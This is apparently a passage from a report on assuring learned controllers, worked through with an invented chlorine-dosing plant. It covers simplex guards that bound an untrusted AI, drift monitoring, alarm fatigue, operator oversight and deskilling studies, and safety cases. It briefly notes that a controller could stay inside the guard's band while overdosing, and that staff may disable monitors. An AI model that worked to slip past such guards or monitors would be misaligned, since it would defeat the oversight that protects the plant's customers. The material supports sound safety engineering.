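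Including a model of the process in the proof is one way to make the connection. The drone benchmark does this with a second small network that approximates how the drone moves. A similar model of the treatment plant would let the utility prove something about the residual itself. The result would depend on the plant model, so the utility would have to check that model the same way as the simulator in the previous section.

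In some applications, engineers cannot write down the property they need to prove. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) gives the example "Always detect pedestrians". The network receives pixels, and nobody has a formula for all the arrangements of pixels that show a pedestrian. Engineers can prove that small changes to one photograph do not alter the network's answer, but this covers only a tiny part of the requirement.

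### A guard for the chlorine controller

Runtime safeguards usually use the simplex arrangement, in which a learned controller normally runs the process while a monitor watches it. If the monitor detects danger, it hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have already verified.

For the invented utility, suppose the demand stays between 1.2 and 1.9 throughout the operating domain, and the residual must stay between 0.8 and 2.0. The simplest safeguard is a device that allows only doses from 2.7 (1.9 + 0.8) to 3.2 (1.2 + 2.0). Any dose in this range keeps the residual within both limits at every demand in the domain, so the device can guarantee them without a sensor. But it would also block a dose of 2.0, which is enough on a normal day, so the learned controller would have little advantage over a pump set permanently to 3.0.

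That constant dose makes a good fallback, since it leaves a residual of 1.8 on a normal day and 1.1 in a storm. With a fallback available, the utility can give the learned controller more freedom:

- The learned controller proposes a dose every five minutes.
- The monitor estimates the demand by subtracting the residual at the outlet from the dose that the same water received.
- The monitor accepts the proposal if it is 1.2 to 1.6 above the estimated demand and also lies within a fixed range of 2.4 to 3.5.
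- Otherwise, the monitor switches the pump to 3.0 until an operator resets it.

The figures of 1.2 and 1.6 allow for old and imperfect readings. Suppose the estimate can be up to 30 minutes out of date by the time the pump has delivered the dose, and the demand never changes faster than 0.7 an hour. The demand could then have changed by up to 0.35. Adding a sensor error of up to 0.05 gives a margin of 0.4, so the monitor aims for a residual between 1.2 (0.8 + 0.4) and 1.6 (2.0 − 0.4). It accepts doses from 2.4 to 2.8 on a normal day and from 3.1 to 3.5 in a storm. Under these assumptions, no proposal from the learned controller can take the residual outside its limits, and an engineer can check this with a page of arithmetic regardless of the network's size.

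Even when the guard never switches, the lowest dose it allows on a normal day is 2.4, a fifth more than the river needs.

### What must be true for it to work

The guarantee depends first on reliable sensors. If the outlet sensor reads 0.3 too high, the monitor underestimates the demand, and the real residual can fall to 0.55. Even if the sensor fails completely and the monitor accepts every dose in the fixed range of 2.4 to 3.5, the residual stays between 0.5 and 2.3. The residual can then fall outside both limits, but the fixed range still prevents a gross overdose. A second outlet sensor would reveal many sensor faults.

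The fallback also has to lead to a safe state. A constant dose of 3.0 keeps the residual within its limits only for demands from 1.0 to 2.2. If a flood pushes the demand to 2.6, the fallback leaves a residual of 0.4, which is too low. The utility would then have to stop taking water from the river and supply its customers from storage, which might last only a few hours. Some systems can reach a safe state more easily. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a failed train that comes to a halt.

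Finally, there has to be enough time to switch to the fallback. A longer delay requires a larger margin, which narrows the band of doses that the monitor can accept. With the figures above, the band disappears once the delay exceeds about 47 minutes. The monitor would then reject every proposal, and the plant would run permanently on the fallback. The utility would need to measure the residual sooner, perhaps with a sensor closer to the dosing point, since a better learned controller would make no difference.

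### Does a guarded system need to trust its AI?

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that engineers can understand machine-learning components well enough to rule out faults in them. They prefer to surround the AI with simpler guards and trust it as little as possible. In the pure form of this approach, the safety argument does not rely on the AI behaving well. They claim such designs can give strong assurance with only weak assumptions about the AI.

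The chlorine guard supports this claim for the residual limits as long as the guard works. But real devices sometimes fail, so the risk also depends on how often the AI needs correcting. The limiter that may fail once in 200 times was good enough only because the controller would propose a gross overdose just once in five years. If the controller instead proposes one every week, the same limiter lets one through about every four years. The utility therefore needs either some evidence about the controller or a far more reliable guard.

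The guard also protects only against hazards that someone specified. A controller that always doses at the top of the accepted band would stay within both limits, but customers would spend years drinking more chlorine by-products than necessary.

Trust matters most for the quality of service. A guarded controller that is always wrong is harmless but useless, because the plant always runs on the fallback. Service can also suffer with a good controller if the monitor rejects sound proposals. At one proposal every five minutes, the monitor makes 288 decisions a day. If sensor noise makes it wrongly reject one in 1,000, the plant switches to the fallback needlessly about twice a week. If an operator takes 12 hours each time to investigate and reset it, the plant spends one day in seven on the fallback, with more taste and more by-products. The same error rate would be intolerable for a railway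 whose fallback is to stop the trains.

Reducing false alarms uses up some of the safety margin. The monitor could hold the last accepted dose and switch only after three rejections in a row, which would filter out most brief sensor noise. But this adds ten minutes of delay and shrinks the accepted band from 0.4 milligrams per litre to 0.17, so the learned controller has to be more precise to stay inside it. Staff who are tired of false alarms may widen the limits or turn the monitor off.

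The claim is weakest where the guard has to interpret a complicated scene. The chlorine monitor reads a number from an ordinary sensor, but a guard for a self-driving car has to locate other vehicles, which usually takes machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this and conclude that such systems need both guards and direct work on the AI's reliability. They suggest using several different methods of perception, so that a single mistake is less likely to affect them all, and placing simpler guards around the more complex ones. A later section considers guards for language-model agents, whose possible actions are much harder to list than doses of chlorine.

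## How is an AI system monitored in service?

The guard described in the previous section checks each chlorine dose before the pump delivers it, but it depends on assumptions that can stop being true, such as the assumption that the outlet sensor is never wrong by more than 0.05 milligrams per litre. The hypothetical utility therefore also has to monitor over days and months whether the river, the sensors, the controller and the staff still behave as they did during testing.

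There is little evidence on how well such monitoring works. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluated monitoring in a live system.

### When the right answer comes late or never

The most direct way to monitor a model is to compare its output with the right answer, but that answer may arrive late or not at all. Naveed and colleagues point out that corrective action can also make the answer impossible to learn. If a model predicts that a generator will fail and the crew replaces a bearing, nobody can tell whether the generator would have failed without the repair.

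Chlorine dosing is an easier case. About half an hour after the pump delivers a dose, the outlet sensor shows how much chlorine is left, so the utility can work out how much the water consumed and what dose it needed. Test results from customers' taps take longer, and the utility may never learn whether anyone fell ill.

| What the utility can monitor | Example | When it is available | How it can mislead |
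|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Temperature and cloudiness, compared with the training records | At once | The river can change harmlessly, or in a way that no sensor measures |
| Outputs | Proposed doses, and how often the guard rejects them | At once | A normal-looking dose is wrong if the demand has changed |
| Delayed outcomes | Residual at the outlet and at the taps | After half an hour; after up to a week | A faulty sensor makes a bad dose look good |
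| Operator overrides | How often operators reject a recommendation, and why | Within minutes | Few rejections may mean good doses or inattentive operators |

Many tools watch only the inputs, because they can do this without knowing the right answers. According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), an earlier review, the shifts they detect may not affect the model's performance. At the utility, an unusually warm spring could set off an input alarm while every dose remained correct. But in the ammonia spill from an earlier section, the inputs would look normal while the doses became too low.

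*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a method designed to ignore harmless shifts. It raises an alarm when models that gave the same predictions on familiar data start to give different ones on new data. Tests on images and health records supported the idea, but the detection rate varied between runs, so the method needs careful tuning. It is most useful where outcomes take months to arrive. The water utility has outcomes within the hour, so it would do better to use them.

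### Adding up small errors

CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest monitoring an AI system's output with statistical process control, a family of methods for spotting unusual readings in an industrial process. One such method, the cumulative sum, adds up small deviations, so it can detect a lasting change even when no single reading looks alarming:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) exceeds h

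Here x(t) is the latest deviation from the target. Subtracting the allowance k each time keeps ordinary scatter from building up. The sum never falls below zero, so a run of good days can't offset a later problem.

Suppose the controller aims for a residual of 1.40 milligrams per litre, the middle of the band that the guard accepts. Daily averages normally scatter around this target with a standard deviation of 0.10. To detect a lasting drop of 0.10, the utility sets x to 1.40 minus the day's average, k to half the drop (0.05), and h to 0.40.

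| Day | Average residual | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.42 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 1.18 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 1.27 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.54 (alarm) |

On day 2, a single low reading raises the sum slightly, and a normal reading the next day returns it to zero. From day 4 the residual stays low, and the alarm comes on day 8. No daily average fell anywhere near the legal-style limit of 0.8 that the utility set for itself, so an alarm at that limit would have stayed silent. (To detect too much chlorine, the utility would run a second sum with x equal to the residual minus 1.40.)

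A lower h gives faster warnings but more false ones. The averages below assume that the daily deviations are independent and normally distributed.

| Alarm level h | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a drop of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 39 days | 4 days |
| 0.4 | 11 months | 8 days |
| 0.5 | 2½ years | 10 days |

Moving from 0.2 to 0.4 adds four days of delay and removes almost nine in ten of the utility's false alarms. Real deviations are not independent, because a storm affects several days in a row, so false alarms would be more frequent than in the table.

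Resetting the target can hide a decline. Suppose the vendor retrains the controller every month and resets the target to the latest month's average. If the residual falls by 0.03 a month, the shortfall against the newest target stays at around 0.03, and the alarm sounds only about once every two months. Staff could dismiss each alarm as a small dip, but after a year the residual would have fallen from 1.40 to 1.04. Measured against the original target, the shortfall would grow every month and the alarms would become more frequent. The utility should keep the original target unless someone has a documented reason to change it.

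A faulty sensor is harder to notice because the controller acts on its readings. Suppose a film grows on the outlet sensor and makes it read 0.1 higher each week. The controller lowers the dose to keep the reading at 1.40, so the chart looks normal, but after three weeks the real residual is 1.10. The error exceeds the guard's allowance of 0.05 within four days. A second sensor may not reveal the error, because it may grow the same film. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output against alternative sources, including their own senses. At the utility, a technician could test the outlet water by hand every day and run a cumulative sum on the difference between the test result and the sensor reading.

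### Why most alarms may be false

As the generator example in the first section showed, even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose one reading in 1,000 comes from a real fault, and a detector catches 99 per cent of faults but also raises an alarm on 1 per cent of healthy readings. Out of 100,000 readings:

- 100 come from faults, and the detector catches 99 of them.
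- 99,900 are healthy, and the detector raises an alarm on 999 of them.

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9 per cent, are real. Catching every fault would barely raise that share, since 100 of 1,099 alarms would then be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

At one reading every five minutes, this detector raises about three alarms a day, which an operator could manage. A control room with 40 such detectors would get about 126 a day, or one every 11 minutes. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to investigate, that is more than 30 hours of work a day, and most of the investigations would find no fault. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error. They advise operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with the rate of real faults.

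A second, independent check makes alarms much more reliable. If a second detector with the same accuracy has to confirm each alarm, the two together catch 98 of the 100 faults and raise about 10 false alarms, so 91 per cent of alarms are real. As with the controller and the limiter, this works only if the two detectors do not share a sensor.

Some evidence on alarm overload comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. AI tools mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. Doctors judge their work partly by the detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 examinations at a hospital in Montreal. With AI, the detection rate was 49.9 per cent in a doctor's first three examinations of the day and 39.9 per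 cent in later ones. Without AI, it stayed at about 40 per cent all day.

General tiredness should have affected both groups, so the result fits the idea that doctors stop responding to alerts. But the result comes from a secondary analysis, and the comparison by time of day does not prove that the alerts caused the drop. Late in the day, doctors lost the benefit of the AI but did no worse with it than without it.

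### From alarm to action

An alarm is only useful if staff know what to do next. A participant in NIST workshops complained that the plan for dealing with an anomaly is often unclear (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*). CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend setting thresholds for returning to non-AI control and keeping a way to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. Their guidance gives no figures because these depend on the plant. The utility might choose the following.

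| What happens | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| The guard rejects a dose | The pump switches to the constant dose of 3.0 | Automatic |
| The river leaves the operating domain | Operators set the dose by hand | The operator on duty, at once |
| The sensor and the hand test differ by more than 0.10 | Operators set the dose by hand until staff recalibrate the sensor | The shift supervisor, at once |
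| The cumulative sum exceeds 0.40 | The controller returns to giving advice while a technician looks for the cause | The shift supervisor, the same day |
| The guard switches to the constant dose six times in a week | The controller stays off until the utility and vendor have reviewed the records | The plant manager |

The last threshold is six because sensor noise alone could cause about two switches a week. The utility should also make the controller harder to restore than to remove, for example by requiring a week of good recommendations first. Otherwise the plant could keep switching back and forth.

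Each threshold has to leave enough time to act. Suppose the residual falls steadily by 0.05 a day. The cumulative sum raises the alarm on the fifth day, when the residual is 1.15, and the staff have another seven days before it reaches 0.8. If the residual fell by 0.05 an hour instead, it would reach 0.8 in 12 hours, before the detector had received a full day's average, so the guard and the ordinary low-chlorine alarm have to deal with fast changes.

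Finding the cause is often the hardest part. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, it was the most frequently reported difficulty, mentioned by 31 sources. A low residual could result from the model, a sensor, weak chlorine or a new source of pollution. The utility therefore needs to log:

- the time and the model version
- all six inputs
- the dose that the controller proposed and the dose that the pump delivered
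- whether the guard or an operator intervened, and the operator's reason

CISA and ASD's ACSC add that the log should identify the AI separately from people and other machines. Otherwise, investigators may not know whether the controller or an operator changed the dose.

If the trouble began with an update, staff can roll back to the previous version of the model. The vendor's contract should let them roll back or switch off the AI without waiting for permission. Rolling back won't help if the river has changed, because the older model learned from older conditions. If staff have replaced a sensor since then, the older model may also be unable to use the new sensor's readings.

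After a change, someone has to decide which checks to repeat. A retrained model needs the replayed storms, any mathematical proofs, and a period of shadow operation. For a replacement sensor, the utility has to check the guard's assumption about sensor error and whether the new readings match those the model learned from. A second river calls for a new operating domain and hazard analysis, even if nobody has touched the software. (Some regulators let makers of medical devices agree plans for certain changes in advance, as a later section explains.)

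### Can an operator be the safeguard?

Many of these responses hand control to an operator, which works only if the operator notices the problem and can still run the plant. Operators may miss the problem because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, and may be unable to run the plant if they have lost the skill.

People may pay less attention because they expect help. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite an experiment in which doctors looking for breast cancer on X-rays detected less when they expected AI support. People also have a social reason to defer to the AI. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that agreeing with the AI can feel less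 risky than overruling it and having to defend a mistake.

Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors perform without AI after they have been using it regularly. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 that doctors performed without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

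The drop may have had other causes, because the researchers looked back at records instead of randomly choosing which doctors would use AI:

- The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after Poland suspended a screening programme and freed capacity for other patients. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that the heavier workload could explain the result.
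- The later patients were slightly younger, and younger patients have fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for this, but only by dividing patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over.
- The data did not include how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that this could significantly affect the detection rate.
- The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

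Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits.

A Norwegian trial supports that reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers removed it. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After the researchers adjusted for the mix of patients, that final rate was not significantly different from the rate before AI.

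Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors were not. But their trial can't rule out a modest loss. The inexperienced doctors had been in the study for about two years on average by the last phase, so ordinary learning may have hidden a decline. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

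The Polish result is still relevant to the utility because its operators would also work alongside the AI on most days and take over on a few. In Poland, AI-assisted examinations had a detection rate of 25.3 per cent, which was higher than the 22.4 per cent for unassisted ones in the same period but lower than the original 28.4 per cent. To measure the controller's benefit, the utility should therefore compare its performance with operators' records from before it was installed.

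Human oversight can still be useful. CISA and ASD's ACSC value it because operators know the context and can correct errors, and because taking part in decisions keeps them in practice. Oversight has a reasonable chance of working when operators have time, independent information and the authority to act. The colonoscopy studies do not test those conditions, but without them operators may be unable to notice an error or correct it.

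In the first phase, a recommendation every five minutes would give an operator 144 decisions in a 12-hour shift. Approval could be required only for dose changes of more than 0.1, which would leave the operator time to check the river. The operator also needs the hand test, because the screen shows the same sensor readings that the controller uses. Operators must be able to switch to the constant dose without asking a manager, and without being blamed if the controller turns out to have been right. Regular shifts without the controller would keep them in practice, though nobody has established how many they need.

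The utility can measure how well its operators catch mistakes. It could insert 20 bad recommendations over several months, with the software set never to carry them out. If the operators reject 12, their estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 36 to 81 per cent. This estimate is useful, but the limiter described in an earlier section had to work at least 199 times out of 200, so an operator can't replace it.

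### Learning from other plants

Even good monitoring at one plant reveals little about rare failures. If a design causes one gross overdose in 1,000 years of operation on average, a utility that runs it for 20 years has a 98 per cent chance of never seeing one. A hundred utilities running the same design would together see about one every ten years.

They can learn faster from near misses. In the earlier example, the controller proposed a gross overdose once in five years and the limiter stopped it. At that rate, 100 plants would have 20 near misses a year. If 15 of them happened within a day of someone cleaning a sensor, the vendor could find the cause before anyone was hurt. A single utility would see one event every five years and probably dismiss it as a fluke.

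A useful report would include the log from the hours before the event, the model version, the response and the cause, if known. Utilities, including those with nothing to report, also need to share how long they have run the controller. Twenty near misses in 100 years of combined operation imply a rate ten times higher than 20 in 1,000 years.

Rao and colleagues describe the system for sharing this kind of information as immature, based on three workshops and 87 papers, mainly about generative AI. They cite research that found no central body to receive reports of AI flaws, and other research that found incident databases using different criteria. Workshop participants added that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. News outlets will not report a dose that a limiter blocked, for example. Logs may also contain personal or confidential data that an operator cannot legally share.

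The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC points operators to a voluntary US scheme for sharing information about AI cybersecurity incidents, but a controller that doses badly because of a dirty sensor is not a cybersecurity incident. The invented utility's contract could require the vendor to collect near-miss reports from every customer and share the results with all customers. A later section covers the reports that the law requires.

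## How is the evidence assembled, and who checks it?

Before the hypothetical utility lets the controller set the dose itself, it should have results from simulated storms, the calculations behind the guard and a plan for monitoring. None of these alone is enough to show that the plant will be safe, so engineers combine such material into a structured argument called a safety case.

A safety case contains claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the pump switches to the constant dose within one minute". The evidence might be the results of 100 switching tests. The argument is the reason those tests support the claim, for example that they included a power cut and a lost network connection. Engineers often draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

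### A small safety case

For the second phase, the utility's top claim might be that the residual at the outlet stays between 0.8 and 2.0 milligrams per litre whenever the river is inside the operating domain. The argument is that the pump delivers either a dose the guard has accepted or the constant dose of 3.0, and that both are safe. This argument relies on three sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
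|---|---|
| Every dose that the guard accepts keeps the residual within its limits, provided the guard's assumptions hold | The arithmetic behind the guard, and bench tests in which it rejected bad doses |
| When the guard rejects a dose, the pump switches to 3.0, which also keeps the residual within its limits | Switching tests on the real pump, and calculated residuals of 1.8 on a normal day and 1.1 in a storm |
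| The guard's assumptions hold at this plant | Ten years of river records, a measurement of the delay, and monthly calibration certificates for the outlet sensor |

The case relies on the guard, so the learned controller does not appear in the table. The utility would need separate evidence to claim that the controller saves chlorine or reduces by-products.

Sensor drift could make this case's top claim false, even though the arithmetic and the switching tests are sound. The guard allows for a sensor error of 0.05, but in the earlier example a film on the outlet sensor made it read 0.1 higher each week. The sensor could pass its monthly calibration and read 0.4 too high by the next one. The guard would then accept doses that were too low, and the residual could fall to 0.5.

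The daily hand test reduces this doubt but does not remove it. Under the utility's rules, operators take over when the sensor and the hand test differ by more than 0.10, twice the error the guard allows for. At an error of 0.10, the residual could still fall to 0.75. The film also grows a little between tests, so even if the hand test is exact, the guard should allow for an error of about 0.12. This narrows the band of doses the guard accepts from 0.40 to 0.26 milligrams per litre. Each rule looked reasonable when the utility chose it, and the conflict becomes obvious only when both are used in the same argument.

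### Collecting evidence during development

Engineers who start the safety case after the product is finished may find that nobody kept the evidence they need. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method, developed at the University of York, for building the case alongside the model. The method has six stages, and engineers finish each one by filling in a template for part of the argument.

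1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the plant's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. They take other equipment and people into account, so the guard would reduce what the utility demands of the controller.
2. **Safety requirements.** They turn those requirements into something they can measure on the model. In one of the method's examples, "identify pedestrians" becomes a rule that the box drawn around a person is no more than 10 per cent larger than necessary. For the controller, the rule might be that its dose is within 0.2 of the ideal in 999 out of 1,000 decisions, with storms counted separately.
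3. **Data management.** They specify data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then gather separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for predicting kidney failure, whose training data came overwhelmingly from men (93.6 per cent).
4. **Model learning.** Developers train several candidate models, choose one using the internal test data, and record the reasons for their decisions.
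5. **Verification.** Other engineers check every safety requirement by testing, mathematical proof or both. The more critical the model, the more independent they should be, up to working for a different organisation.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the wider system and test it in realistic scenarios. They also list the errors they expect from it and show that the system can tolerate them.

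A failure at any stage can send the engineers back to an earlier one. Complete data are rarely possible, so the developers have to find out what is missing and explain why the gaps are acceptable. For example, a model that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction faces 16,856 combinations.

Hawkins and colleagues insist that developers must not see the verification data. Otherwise, developers could fix the particular cases in the data without fixing the general weakness. The people who gather these data look for realistic ways to make the model fail. At the utility, they might choose storms that arrive just after a cold night, when the water is muddy and near freezing.

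### What a separate team can find

In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted AMLAS for software that learns by trial and error from a reward. They tried it on a simulated delivery vehicle. The developers tested the vehicle on 1,000 missions with objects in random positions. A verification team then ran 500 more random missions, and another 250 in which the vehicle started close to an obstacle.

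| Requirement | Developers' test | Verifiers' random test | Starts near an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches its goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hits the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both random tests but failed to meet two of its three requirements when it started near an obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise the developers to revise their plans for training and testing.

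Some of these results are weaker than they look, and an outside reviewer could have pointed out the problems. With 250 missions, a success rate of 57.6 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 51 to 64 per cent, so the vehicle might have missed the target by chance. The developers' rate of 60.2 per cent has an interval of 57 to 63 per cent, so they might also have passed by chance. The requirement on unsafe zones applies to each mission, but both teams measured an average, and an average of 15.9 can include many missions above 20. The printed formulas for a further check also swap the codes for "reached the goal" and "hit the obstacle", although the reported results are evidently for the intended properties.

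The example is relevant to chlorine dosing because each dose affects later readings. Imrie and colleagues argue that engineers should judge this kind of controller on sequences of actions rather than single ones. The utility's verifiers should therefore examine how the controller handles a whole storm.

AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes the wider system's requirements are correct. If the utility set the wrong residual limits, engineers could follow all six stages and still produce a dangerous controller. The York researchers later published system-level guidance called SACE, which sits above AMLAS, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists published safety cases for detecting wildfires by satellite,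 braking for pedestrians and treating sepsis. These cases show that engineers can apply the method in different fields, but not that it leads to fewer accidents than other methods.

### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a similar process as part of its rules for approving aircraft systems. Existing aviation software standards are designed for software developed from written requirements, so EASA introduced "learning assurance" for components built with machine learning. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) defines it as everything developers do to gain enough confidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component performs as required.

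Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA's version is a W because developers verify the model twice. They first write the requirements and define an operating domain for the learned component, which is more detailed than the one for the whole system. They use this domain to select data, then train the model and verify it, reaching the middle peak of the W. Next they convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because conversion can change its output, for example through rounding. Finally, they independently check the data and the learning process and confirm that the component meets its requirements.

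EASA does not prescribe particular tools or methods, so developers have to justify their own. In a paper for other aviation authorities, EASA lists the evidence it expects, including robustness tests, performance monitoring, and controls on how developers select and label data.

None of this is a final rule yet. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, as AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, which EASA calls Levels 1 and 2. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is due to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA extended its guidance to reinforcement learning and to Level 3,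 which it calls advanced automation. The chlorine controller would resemble a Level 1 system while it recommends doses, but would be closer to Level 3 once it sets them itself.

### Functional-safety documents for AI

Engineers who already use the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 can turn to ISO/IEC TR 5469. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published it in January 2024 to connect functional safety with AI. It helps them classify an AI component in two ways.

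The assessment starts with what the component does. An AI component might carry out a safety function, help engineers design one, affect one indirectly, or be fully separate from it. The learned chlorine controller affects the safety function indirectly because its mistakes determine how often the limiter has to act. If the utility replaced the limiter with a neural network, the network would carry out the safety function itself, and the utility would need much stronger evidence for it.

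Engineers then ask whether they know how to assure the technology. Existing standards may be enough, or additional methods may fill the gaps. For the hardest class of technology, no known combination of methods is enough, which gives the utility another reason to keep the limiter conventional.

TR 5469 is final, but it is a technical report and contains no requirements, so a vendor cannot properly claim to "comply" with it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements, along with guidance and worked examples. It was still a draft in 2025, so the utility should check its status before naming it in a contract. Even once published, it would rank below a full international standard because it is a technical specification.

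### When a case persuades its own authors

Hawkins and colleagues use a common definition under which a safety case should be "compelling". Critics see a risk of confirmation bias in this, because people who need approval for a system have a reason to look for evidence that it is safe and to explain away the rest. Leveson has therefore argued that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe.

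The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up the safety case between 2001 and 2005. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent review and reported in 2009 that the safety case had missed serious dangers. Those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified, but gave the ministry the impression that the job was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading the reports.

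Confirmation bias explains only part of this failure. Haddon-Cave also criticised incompetence, complacency and cost-cutting, and the same people might have done no better with a checklist. But the safety case itself did harm, because it gave everyone involved reason to believe somebody had examined the dangers properly.

Supporters of safety cases reply that authors should write their doubts into the case. Bloomfield and Rushby, among others, recommend recording "defeaters", meaning reasons why a claim might be false. For example, the utility would list the film on the chlorine sensor beside the claim it threatens, with the name of the person responsible and the evidence that would settle the doubt. The list must also reach whoever decides whether to switch the system on. The Nimrod's open hazards were in the files, but the customer did not know how many there were.

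As a further protection, the utility could ask engineers who had no part in the project to spend two weeks arguing that the plant is unsafe. The Nimrod had an independent adviser and was still unsafe, so the utility should also ask for a written list of the documents the challengers read, the objections they raised and the answers they received.

It also helps to state how confident people are in each claim. Suppose the utility's engineers are 95 per cent sure of each of the three sub-claims in the chlorine case. If their doubts are independent, they should be only about 86 per cent sure that all three are true (0.95³). To be 95 per cent sure of the top claim, they would need to be more than 98 per cent sure of each sub-claim. These percentages are judgements, and someone who wants approval can set them too high, so they are more useful for deciding which claim needs better evidence than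 for deciding whether to approve the system.

### Who should do the checking?

Whoever checks the evidence needs access to it, the skill to recognise problems, and enough independence to report them. Each of the four obvious candidates for this role has weaknesses.

| Checker | Access | Independence | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full access to the model, data and failed tests, but little to the plant | Low, because it profits from the sale | Knows the model, but perhaps not water treatment |
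| Operator | Full access to the plant and its records, but often only a summary of the vendor's tests | Moderate; it answers for any harm but may want the savings | Knows the process, but seldom machine learning |
| Paid third party | Whatever the contract allows | Higher, but it may want the client's next contract | Varies widely |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Usually the highest | Knows the sector, but may lack AI specialists |

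It makes sense to divide the work. The developer is in the best position to test the model, and the operator to check assumptions about the river and the sensors. A third party can examine confidential material that the vendor will not show a customer. A regulator can insist on seeing evidence that nobody would volunteer, if the law gives it that power. (A later section covers conformity assessment in the EU, which sometimes involves an outside body.)

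Buying independent assurance is difficult because the profession is new. The British government's plan for third-party AI assurance, published in September 2025, acknowledged that the quality of what assurance companies sell is unclear, according to techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation launches Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*. The government wants a group of professional and standards bodies to draw up a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and rules on what information assurers need. Professional certification would come later. Until then, the utility would have to judge an assessor by its previous work.

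### A trial of third-party assurance

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a process for outside assessors and tried it on two real systems. The assessor interviews everyone from managers to users and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then gives each stage of the project two grades, one for how the team worked and one for the results, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

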